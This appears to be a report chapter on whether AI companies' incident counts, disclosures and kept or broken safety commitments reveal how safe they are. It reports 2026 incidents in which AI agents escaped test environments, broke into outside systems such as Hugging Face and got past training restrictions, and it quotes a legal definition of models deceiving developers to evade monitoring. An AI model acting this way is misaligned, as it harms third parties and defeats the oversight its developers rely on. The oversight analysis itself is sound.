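Howell and colleagues tested whether regulators could use incident reporting rates to judge how safe a hospital is. They had almost 5.9 million reports from 148 hospital trusts (organisations that run one or more hospitals) and compared the trusts using data from 2011. The correlation between reporting rates and adjusted death rates was −0.01, so a trust's reporting rate was no help in predicting its death rate. Reporting rates didn't track patients' ratings of their care either. Howell and colleagues recommended against using reporting rates to assess safety.

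A moderately strong relationship would probably have shown up among nearly 150 trusts. But adjusted death rates are a rough measure of safety. Howell and colleagues cite research in which these rates were only weakly associated with the proportion of deaths that better care could have avoided.

The paper's summary says that hospitals with more reports faced fewer negligence claims, but the relationship isn't statistically significant in the paper's tables. The tables do show that trusts with more claims reported more incidents in which patients came to harm. A simple explanation is that harmful incidents lead to lawsuits. Staff may also be more careful to document an incident when they expect a claim.

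Reporting was higher at trusts whose staff said they were encouraged to report incidents (correlation 0.26) and lower at trusts whose staff said people involved in incidents were punished (−0.18). These correlations are weak, so most of the variation between trusts has other causes.

Together, the hospital studies are a good reason not to be reassured by a low count of incident reports, but they don't show that a high count means a hospital is safe.

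### Complaints inside companies

The best evidence from ordinary companies concerns internal hotlines, which staff use to report anything from harassment to fraud. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 American public companies. They found that companies with more internal reports later had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits, even though one could reasonably expect more complaints to mean more problems and more trouble to come.

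In an earlier version of the study, *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), Stubben and Welch compared companies whose hotline use differed by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much a group varies. The company with heavier use had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the next year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, it had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements.

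Hotlines may prevent lawsuits by giving managers a chance to fix problems early. But good management might both encourage complaints and reduce lawbreaking, in which case adding a hotline to a badly run company would achieve little. Companies whose accounts showed more signs of earnings manipulation used their hotlines less, either because their managers didn't want complaints or because active hotlines discourage manipulation. The data fit both explanations.

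NAVEX, which supplied the data, also has a commercial interest in the results because it sells the hotlines. Its article *The Value of Whistleblowing and Hotline Reporting* promotes the results and links heavy hotline use to fewer complaints to regulators, but the 2018 account reported no association between the two.

More than half the reports were about personnel matters such as discrimination, and only 8% concerned workplace safety. A large number of hotline reports at an AI company might therefore be better evidence about its managers than about its models. Outsiders usually can't see the number, because few AI companies publish anything about how their whistleblowing channels perform.

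### Confidential reports in aviation

In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme for individual workers, but it decided that the programme would work better if somebody else received the reports. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009), the FAA chose NASA as an independent third party with no power to punish anyone. Pilots, controllers and mechanics can describe their own mistakes to NASA without identifying themselves to the regulator.

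Officials expected more than 108,000 reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in 2019, according to General Aviation News' *More than 108,000 ASRS reports will be filed in 2019* (2019). The reports cover incidents ranging from mistakenly entering the controlled airspace around a busy airport to near misses with drones. Removing the fear of punishment raises the chance of disclosure in the formula for expected reports, so a large total is partly a sign that the system works.

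NASA doesn't treat the number of incident reports as a measure of danger. When it published 50 reports about drones, it warned that it is hard to infer from voluntary reports how common a problem is, according to Business Jet Traveler's *Nothing Mysterious About This Drone Report*. Some people in aviation don't know the reporting system exists, so their incidents are missing. The reports are valuable because somebody reads them and warns others, and one good report may be enough to prompt a warning.

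Official counts of airline incidents are a poor guide to safety too. In slides published by the aviation research group NEXTOR (2019), the statistician Arnold Barnett compares such counts with passengers' risk of death. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, accidents and incidents per 100,000 American domestic flights doubled, while the risk of death per flight fell by two-thirds.

Barnett also compared major American airlines from 1990 to early 1996. Here a negative correlation means that airlines with more recorded events had a lower risk of passenger deaths:

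| Events counted | Correlation with passenger death risk |
|---|---|
| Incidents only | −0.10 |
| Accidents and incidents | −0.21 |
| Accidents only | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents only | −0.34 |

Removing the minor events moves the correlations further in the wrong direction. I wouldn't conclude that serious accidents make airlines safer, because there are only a few major airlines and fatal crashes are so rare that one can change an airline's death risk completely. Comparisons between AI companies have the same problem.

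### When more reports are bad news

An AI company can have a high incident count because a lot goes wrong there, so a high count doesn't show that the company is careful.

The more visible an incident is, the less the company affects whether it gets reported. An airline can't conceal a crash with two hundred people on board. Incidents like that are almost certain to be detected and disclosed, so the number of reports is close to the number of incidents. If an AI company has five publicly visible disasters and its competitors have none, greater openness is unlikely to explain the difference.

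Outsiders would rarely hear of near misses unless the company volunteered them. In the English hospital data, 70.3% of reports described incidents that did no harm and 0.9% described severe harm or death, a ratio of about 78 to 1. Nobody knows the ratio for AI companies, but if a company reports two serious incidents and no near misses, it probably isn't noticing the near misses or isn't talking about them.

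A company might also notice and publish its incidents but do nothing about them. Stubben and Welch's explanation for the lower fines depends on managers acting on what they hear. A second report of the same failure is therefore a worse sign than the first, particularly if the company had said it fixed the problem.

Rewarding companies for reporting more incidents would also weaken the evidence. If an index gave points for each incident reported, a company could raise its score by publishing hundreds of trivial ones. Hospitals and airlines have long-standing categories for sorting their reports, but AI companies have not agreed on whether a failed attack, a strange test result and a break-in each count as one incident.

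### What AI companies promise to report

The *AI Safety Index* has an indicator for serious incident reporting, which covers both what companies promise to report and what they have published. The Future of Life Institute gives this picture for the Summer 2026 edition:

| Company | Commitment to tell governments | Public reports listed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A process for identifying incidents and reporting them within legal deadlines | 3 misuse reports, all in 2025 |
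| OpenAI | No written requirement to notify any outside body | 9 misuse reports, 2024–2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Aims to share information if a model poses a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety | 1 misuse report, in 2025 |
| Meta | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, "as appropriate" | None, but promises to update a model's preparedness report after a major incident |
| xAI, Mistral | None found | None found |
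| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | Chinese law requires reports on unlawful content and misuse | None listed |

The counts in the last column are a poor measure of how often people misuse each company's models. OpenAI has nine times as many reports as Google, but it also has an enormous number of users, has chosen to publish regularly, and may look harder for misuse. Each report also covers several cases, so the counts don't give the number of incidents either.

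These publications also describe only criminals, spies and propagandists whom the company caught and banned, which makes the company look fairly good. A company has less reason to volunteer a failure in its testing, so these nine reports are weak evidence that it would promptly report its own failures.

Google DeepMind's promise applies only when a model's capabilities reach one of the company's danger thresholds. If a model broke into a stranger's computer without having reached a threshold, the promise would not require Google DeepMind to tell anyone.

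Companies also tell each other things that the public doesn't hear. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. In February 2026, the forum said its members had shared such information, but it didn't say which companies had shared what. The sharing may well make the models safer, but outsiders can't use it to compare the companies.

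### What the law requires them to report

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a "critical safety incident" in the same way. As the Future of Life Institute summarises it, there are four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
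- A model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

The first three definitions require actual harm. If thieves copied a company's most capable model but hadn't yet hurt anyone with it, the theft wouldn't meet the first definition. If a model broke into another company's computers, the incident might not meet any of the four unless the model also deceived its developer in the way the fourth describes. Only the fourth covers anything like a near miss, and outsiders are least likely to discover near misses for themselves.

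| | California | New York (from January 2027) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock starts | When the developer discovers the incident | When it determines that one has occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief | When the company becomes aware that its model was involved |
| First report | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | No separate deadline listed |

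New York's rule is stricter about when the reporting clock starts. A company there can't delay it by putting off a formal finding once the facts are reasonably clear. But in both states, the clock doesn't start while a company knows nothing about an incident, so a company with poor monitoring could go years without reporting an incident or missing a deadline.

The EU Code deals with detection more directly by requiring signatories to follow media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and other outsiders a clear way to report incidents. After the first report, signatories must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They must explain the root cause and what they did about it, which is much more informative than a count of incidents. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral have signed, and xAI has signed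 the safety chapter. Meta declined, so it has not committed to this timetable, but the AI Act's own obligations still apply to it.

All these reports go to authorities. California keeps them confidential and will publish only yearly summaries. Aviation also uses confidentiality to encourage people to speak, but NASA protects individual workers from their regulator, while California receives reports from companies it can fine. Because the public summaries won't name companies, outsiders won't be able to use them to judge a particular developer.

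### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several AI systems got into computers outside their developers' control, mostly during tests of their hacking abilities. None of this was public when the *AI Safety Index* stopped collecting evidence in June.

| Event | When it happened | When the company knew | First public disclosure | Who disclosed it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 16 | Hugging Face |
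| Anthropic's models breached three organisations | Tests dating back to April | By July 30 | July 30 | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's agents probed US government websites | Summer | By late September | Late September | OpenAI |
| An OpenAI agent got past internet restrictions during training | September 20 | By September 25 | By September 25 | OpenAI |

*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026) and *Fortune*'s coverage of it give the dates for the first case. By their account, the victim announced the attack four days before OpenAI worked out, on July 20, that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI couldn't have disclosed its role before then, so the delay up to that date was a failure of detection. A reader who looked only at what OpenAI chose to publish would have missed that failure.

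The public dates don't show when Anthropic found its breaches. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports a disclosure on July 30 about tests that went back to April. Anthropic might have found the breaches in July and published them within days, which would suggest weak monitoring but good disclosure. Or it might have found them in spring and waited, which would suggest good monitoring but poor disclosure. Its announcement came two weeks after Hugging Face's, so Hugging Face's trouble may also have prompted Anthropic to search its own records.

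These cases also show that incident counts can be arbitrary. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face, which could be counted as one incident or 700. Anthropic's announcement covered three models and three victims, and Reuters reported in September that the company had disclosed a fourth hacking incident. Either company could have the worse record, depending on what is counted.

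METR's report is better evidence than the count, because an outside group examined how the agents behaved and published its findings under its own name. OpenAI's report and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, came out on the same day, August 26. Readers can compare the three accounts, which they can't do when a company is the only source on its own incident.

The two September rows show that even a disclosed incident can be hard to interpret. The Associated Press linked OpenAI's decision to pause training of its latest models to the probing of government websites over the summer. The Press Trust of India, drawing on OpenAI's report, linked it to the agent that got past the restrictions on September 20. OpenAI disclosed the September 20 incident within five days, much faster than it disclosed the summer incidents. It may have become quicker to disclose after Hugging Face, or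 it may have noticed this incident sooner.

The written policies of OpenAI and Anthropic were poor guides to what the public would learn about incidents. By June, OpenAI had said it had no written requirement to notify anyone outside the company, but it later published a technical report. Anthropic's policy suggested that it had a working process for spotting incidents and would report them to the authorities where the law required. The policy gave no particular reason to expect a public announcement, but Anthropic made one.

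The laws may not have required much more. The attack on Hugging Face caused no reported deaths or injuries, so California's law would probably have required a report only if the attack counted as deception that raised catastrophic risk. If it did, OpenAI had until August 4, 15 days after it identified its agents, to tell the state. Any such filing would be confidential, so its absence from the public record doesn't mean OpenAI missed the deadline.

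OpenAI and Anthropic also have the two highest grades in the *AI Safety Index*. Counting the incidents in the table against them would rank them below companies that have disclosed much less. They probably run more large tests of their models' hacking abilities than most of the others, which gives them more chances to have this kind of accident and to notice it. Mistral has disclosed one near miss, Large 4's attempt to go beyond its testing environment, and outsiders can't know how many others there were.

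## Checking published commitments against conduct

Outsiders can learn about an AI company's safety work when something goes wrong, as they did in the summer of 2026. They can also take a promise the company has published and look for the event that should follow. This is the most direct way for people who can't see the company's records to test whether it does what it promised.

### Turning a promise into a prediction

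A promise is easy to test if it has a trigger, an action, a deadline and a place where outsiders can look for the result. "We will publish our evaluation results" contains only an action. "We will publish our evaluation results on our website on the day we release a model" has all four. Before the next release, a reader can predict from it that the new model's evaluation results will appear on the website on release day.

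Some commitments are never tested because the condition that triggers them never occurs. For example, if none of a company's models has reached a danger threshold, nobody can say that the company has kept its promise to pause there. Outsiders can't check other commitments because only the company knows whether the triggering condition has occurred.

Writing the prediction down before the event helps because, afterwards, critics will be tempted to read a vague sentence as a firm promise, and the company to find an exception in it.

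As with publishing a policy, keeping a promise is weak evidence of care if nearly every company does it, while breaking one is a bad sign.

### xAI and the missing Grok 4 report

xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and promised in it to make evaluation results public. The obvious prediction was that its next major model would come with a report. xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025 without one, and published a model report on August 20, six weeks later.

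xAI published its model report six weeks after releasing the model. It hadn't set a clear deadline, so whether it broke its promise is open to interpretation. A reader who recorded a failure in July could have changed that to a promise kept late by September. The delay still mattered, because a model report is most useful when people are deciding whether to rely on a new model.

The delay doesn't show that xAI skipped its tests. It may have run them before the release and kept the results private, which would be a failure of transparency, or run them after the release, which would be a failure of practice. The dates of the tests therefore matter more than the date of the report.

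xAI published the final version of its framework on the same day as the Grok 4 report, and some of the draft's thresholds were missing from it. Dropping a threshold from a draft isn't as serious as breaking a final rule, since companies publish drafts partly to find out what needs changing. But xAI presumably knew Grok 4's results by the time it settled the final text. The thresholds in that text therefore couldn't serve as advance limits for Grok 4, and readers could no longer hold the model to the missing ones.

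### The promises to the White House

Sixteen companies made essentially the same eight promises to the White House in 2023 and 2024, which makes them easier to compare than companies that each wrote their own rules. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the wording of the promises to split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They then looked for evidence that each company had kept its promises, using only what the companies had published by December 31, 2024, and ignoring leaks and news reports.

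Two researchers scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 75.6% of the 480 decisions. The whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement arose because the promises were vague. One promise, for example, is to "protect children", with no indication of what would be enough.

OpenAI had the highest overall score, 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. The average was 53.3%, and Apple came last with 13.3%, although it had signed ten months or more after the others. The scores varied a great deal between commitments:

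| Commitment | Average of 16 companies | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Public reporting | 64% | 71% | 100% | 86% | 71% | 14% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 75% | 50% | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| Sharing information on risks | 53% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| Testing models for dangerous behaviour | 35% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 67% | 0% |
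| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% | 67% | 0% | 67% | 67% | 0% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Protecting model weights | 23% | 67% | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0% |

The paper's abstract gives 17% for the protection of model weights instead of 23%. The whole difference comes from the software company Palantir, which scores 0% in one version and 100% in the other.

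Wang and colleagues gave a company 0 wherever they didn't find enough public evidence, even though only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Apple had public evidence for only 4 of the 30 indicators, but it may have done much more. Wang and colleagues argue that companies that make such prominent public promises should expect outsiders to judge them by public evidence. That's a fair rule for accountability, but it means 53.3% is an estimate of how much companies have shown publicly rather than how much they've done.

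The rule is harshest on security, where companies have some reason not to disclose what they do. But at least one company had publicly met each of the three security indicators, so the others could probably have disclosed something without making theft easier.

Other scoring decisions make companies look better. A company that doesn't make audio or image models gets a full score for marking their output, because it has nothing to mark. The average is 92% across all companies, but 83.9% among the eight that make such models. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

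The study also can't show that the promises changed the companies' conduct. The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4% and the other ten 40.7%, but the members may already have been doing more of this work. To test the effect of a promise, an outsider would need to know what the company did before making it. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they changed.

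Headlines sometimes refer to broken commitments when the underlying comparison is with some other standard. The Future of Life Institute announced the results of its Winter 2025 index under the headline *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), but the shortfall described in the text is against "emerging global standards". A company can fall short of those standards while keeping all its commitments.

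### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

Since January 2026, a large developer that breaks its own safety framework may also be breaking California's SB 53. The Midas Project, which checks OpenAI's documents, has used this law to accuse the company of lawbreaking. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, was its only full-time employee in 2025, according to The San Francisco Standard's *OpenAI targets another nonprofit in surging campaign against critics* (2025). OpenAI subpoenaed the group that year and accused it of taking money from Elon Musk, who owns the rival company xAI. Johnston denies this. The group clearly opposes OpenAI, but its allegations rest largely on public documents, so readers can check them without trusting the group.

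Critics have accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules on three occasions in 2026:

| | What OpenAI had promised | What critics said | What OpenAI replied |
|---|---|---|---|
| February: GPT-5.3-Codex | Safeguards against a model working against its developer, if cyber risk is "High" | It released the model without them | The rule applies only if the model can also work alone for long periods |
| July: models that attacked Hugging Face | A halt to development if cyber risk is "Critical" | The attack seemed to meet the definition | A review was under way |
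| September: GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra | A risk tier for each new model in each of four areas | The model reports contain no tiers | It assessed the models under another framework and complied with the law |

In the February dispute, OpenAI called the wording of its own framework "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the report published with the model (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the text didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if the text was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. A company that settles the meaning of a rule in the same document that announces the release is in effect deciding for itself whether it complied.

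Even on OpenAI's reading, the exemption depends on whether GPT-5.3-Codex could work alone for long periods. OpenAI said its tests and internal experts had found no such ability, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led benchmarks of autonomous work.

OpenAI handled uncertainty about the model's hacking ability more cautiously than uncertainty about its autonomy. In its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, OpenAI treated the model as High risk for cybersecurity although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached that level. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy, it would have triggered the disputed safeguards.

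OpenAI's reply also implies a new prediction. If the safeguards are necessary when a model combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, they should have been in place for the first model that did. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, and Sol was one of the models that attacked Hugging Face over several days. Johnston asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI might answer that they cover heavy internal use rather than tests, or that they existed and failed. Either answer would be more informative than a dispute about the framework's wording.

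The attack also raised the question of the halt. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has crossed its own red lines* (Nolan, 2026) describes two routes to a Critical rating. A model can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-defended systems, or carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target after receiving only a general goal. Johnston thought the attack qualified on a plain reading. But he conceded that the first route requires flaws "of all severity levels", and nobody outside knew whether those in the attack were severe enough.

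OpenAI later took some of the steps a halt would involve. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* reports that OpenAI temporarily paused part of its work on frontier models, tightened containment and slowed training. In September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical and released it. This didn't necessarily breach the framework, which requires a halt only until OpenAI has "specified" suitable safeguard standards. To check whether OpenAI kept its pledge, outsiders would need to know when it first judged a model to be Critical, when it settled those standards and what development continued in between.

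The September allegation is the easiest to check. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian article based on *Fortune*'s reporting, each new model should get a tier from one to three in every area. The Midas Project looked for tiers in the reports on the next three releases and found none.

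OpenAI answered that its older Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its approach. But the Midas Project points out that this framework has no separate assessment of loss of control, so an assessment under it can't fully replace the missing tiers. OpenAI also describes the newer document as the one focused on "specific regulatory obligations", so it is odd for OpenAI to set that document aside in an argument about the law.

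Still, OpenAI may have assigned a tier even if its public report omits it. If the framework requires only an internal rating, OpenAI could have complied without publishing it. This is the company's strongest defence, and it could settle the matter by releasing the ratings with their original dates.

### What California has done

No court or regulator has publicly decided whether the release of GPT-5.3-Codex broke SB 53. In February, the attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation.

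In September, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack. He then subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a broader inquiry into its cybersecurity incidents (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On November 16, the state sued OpenAI.

According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the suit claims that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance and that the company broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about safety. That law covers unlawful business practices generally, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle form part of the second claim, but press reports of the suit mention no such breach. No court has ruled on either claim.

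California's claim that OpenAI made misleading statements compares what the company published with what it did. According to the attorney general's office, OpenAI had assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight. A company with such oversight would be expected to notice when its agents escape, but the state alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed the signs. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

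SB 53 may be a weak tool for this case. Diario TI reports that in August OpenAI asked California to add more explicit duties to monitor models during training and testing. If the present law doesn't spell out those duties, the state would have to show that OpenAI promised such monitoring in its framework and failed to do it.

### When companies change the promise

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. Reviewers for the Summer 2026 *AI Safety Index* said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause near specified danger thresholds. According to Axios, they called this "moving the goalposts" and said it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Several reviewers are well known for their concern about advanced AI, but anyone can check their claim by comparing the old and new texts.

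Anthropic made the clearest change. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy no longer promises a pause whenever its safeguards are inadequate, and the company may continue development if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argues that a pause by one careful developer could let less careful ones take the lead without making anyone safer.

The change in OpenAI's pledge is less obvious because both versions sound like a promise to stop. Its first framework, from December 2023, allowed further development only if safeguards had brought a model's risk down to High or lower. OpenAI now pledges to halt development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and specifying a safeguard is easier than showing that it works. In 2025, OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without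 comparable protection.

Google DeepMind has said that its use of some measures may depend on whether other developers adopt them, because the measures protect society only if all developers adopt them. Meta's duties also depend on its competitors, because of its condition that a model must "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.

This reasoning is plausible, but competition was already intense when the companies made their original promises. They could reply that they expected rivals or governments to adopt similar rules, and that this didn't happen. If so, they should now be pressing for rules that bind everyone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* notes that Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed. Their support is consistent with the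 reason for dropping unilateral pauses, but it required little of them. What they do when an actual agreement would delay a release will be much better evidence.

### Telling revision from retreat

To compare two versions of a framework, a reader needs dated copies of both. The company may replace the old text on its website, so independent archives are useful. The reader should then compare the versions clause by clause, looking for anything the old text prohibited that the new one allows.

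| Question | Suggests revision | Suggests retreat |
|---|---|---|
| When did the rule change? | Well before any model put it to the test | Just as a model was about to break it |
| Did the company give a reason? | It explained what it had learned | It replaced the text without comment |
| What took the rule's place? | Another rule that outsiders can check | A statement of what the company "may" do |

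These signs can conflict. When Anthropic revised its policy, it explained the change and added regular public risk reports, and outsiders can check whether those reports appear. It also retreated from its commitment to pause, which had been a firm limit on its own conduct. A single label for the new version would hide either the openness or the retreat.

Many changes to a company's safety pages don't alter its commitments. The tracking service ConductAtlas (2026) compared copies of OpenAI's web page about its Frontier Governance Framework from September 2 and September 4. OpenAI had replaced a link to an article on the Hugging Face incident with one to a safety overview of GPT-6 Astra. The framework's rules stayed the same, so an outsider who counted page updates would have wrongly recorded a revision to the framework.

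Stelling and colleagues warn that unless companies publish change logs and explain their changes, outsiders can't easily distinguish legitimate adaptation from weakening. They also point out that an explicit risk tolerance makes weakening visible. Everyone can see a company raise its limit from a hundred deaths to a thousand, but a company that promises to avoid "unacceptable" harm can change what it counts as unacceptable without changing the text. SB 53's requirement to justify material changes within 30 days should make it easier to compare versions, but it can't reveal a change in how a company interprets the same text.

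### Companies that promise little

Suppose one company makes 20 checkable promises and breaks three, while another makes two and keeps both. The first will get all the bad publicity, even though it kept 17 promises and the second kept only two. DeepSeek hasn't published a framework, so it can't be criticized for breaking one.

SB 53 doesn't remove this imbalance. Johnston told Nolan that the law sets a very low floor, because a company can adopt any plan it likes and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

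Outsiders can partly correct for this by checking every company against the same list and recording "never promised" separately from "kept" or "broken". The White House study comes close to doing so because all sixteen companies had made the same commitments. Scrutiny is also uneven, because a watchdog with one full-time employee can't check every developer equally. The three disputes about OpenAI therefore don't show that it breaks its rules more often than companies nobody is checking.

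### What access would add

Someone with access to OpenAI's records could answer many questions that outsiders can't. They could find out whether anyone assigned risk tiers to GPT-6 Astra, and whether staff decided that GPT-5.3-Codex was exempt before they released it or only after the complaint. They still couldn't say exactly what "Critical" covers, because the wording is unclear.

Even a reluctant disclosure can reveal a lot. The complaint in California's lawsuit cites OpenAI's admission that its agents escaped its control more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK notes that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

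A subpoena doesn't guarantee full access. According to The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the complaint describes OpenAI's response as largely "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

Four other arrangements could give outsiders regular access, or make it more reliable:

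| | What the outsiders see | Who chooses them | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Records needed for a yearly audit | Presumably the developer, which must arrange the audit | A redacted report |
| California AB 1405, as drafted in 2025 | Nothing, since it regulates auditors and doesn't order audits | The client, from a state register | The register |
| Embedded evaluators | Work inside the company | The company, unless it agrees otherwise | Whatever the company agrees to |
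| White House accord | Whatever each company gives its outside auditor | The company, unless it agrees otherwise | Nothing by legal right |

Illinois has the strongest of these because its audit is compulsory and the public gets a version of the report. But the duty doesn't start until January 1, 2028, so as of December 2026 there are no audits to read. Auditors also have a reason to be lenient, because the companies they audit pay them and can replace them the next year. Redactions could remove the most useful findings from the public version.

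The 2025 version of AB 1405, a California bill, would make AI auditors enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits that state law requires. It would also let people report auditors' misconduct. A register helps outsiders identify an auditor and find out whether it has a poor record, but it doesn't establish that the auditor can tell a good test for bioweapons risk from a bad one.

Finding the expertise for audits may be the harder problem. OpenAI's proposal for federal regulation includes third-party audits, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out that these audits depend on evaluation methods and certified assessors that don't yet exist. If the standard is weak, a careless company could pass an audit and publish the certificate.

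Embedded evaluators could start sooner. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to placing third-party evaluators inside the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who are present during a model's training can notice a skipped test or a late change to a threshold, which a yearly auditor might have to reconstruct from files. But embedded evaluators may also come to depend on the company's goodwill. The pledges will be much easier to check if the companies name the evaluators, say which records the evaluators can open, and let them publish criticism without approval.

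The White House accord is weaker because it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. On September 29, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, along with Musk and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, signed a statement of principles that commits their companies to "robust internal controls", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The statement also provides for outside auditors. Outsiders can check first whether each company names an auditor, and then whether that auditor ever publishes a finding the company would have preferred to keep private.

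Courts may require AI companies to give outsiders access before such access is routine. Tom's Hardware reports that Florida's attorney general has asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight. If a court grants it, the terms of the order will determine whether the overseers can report to the public or only to the judge.
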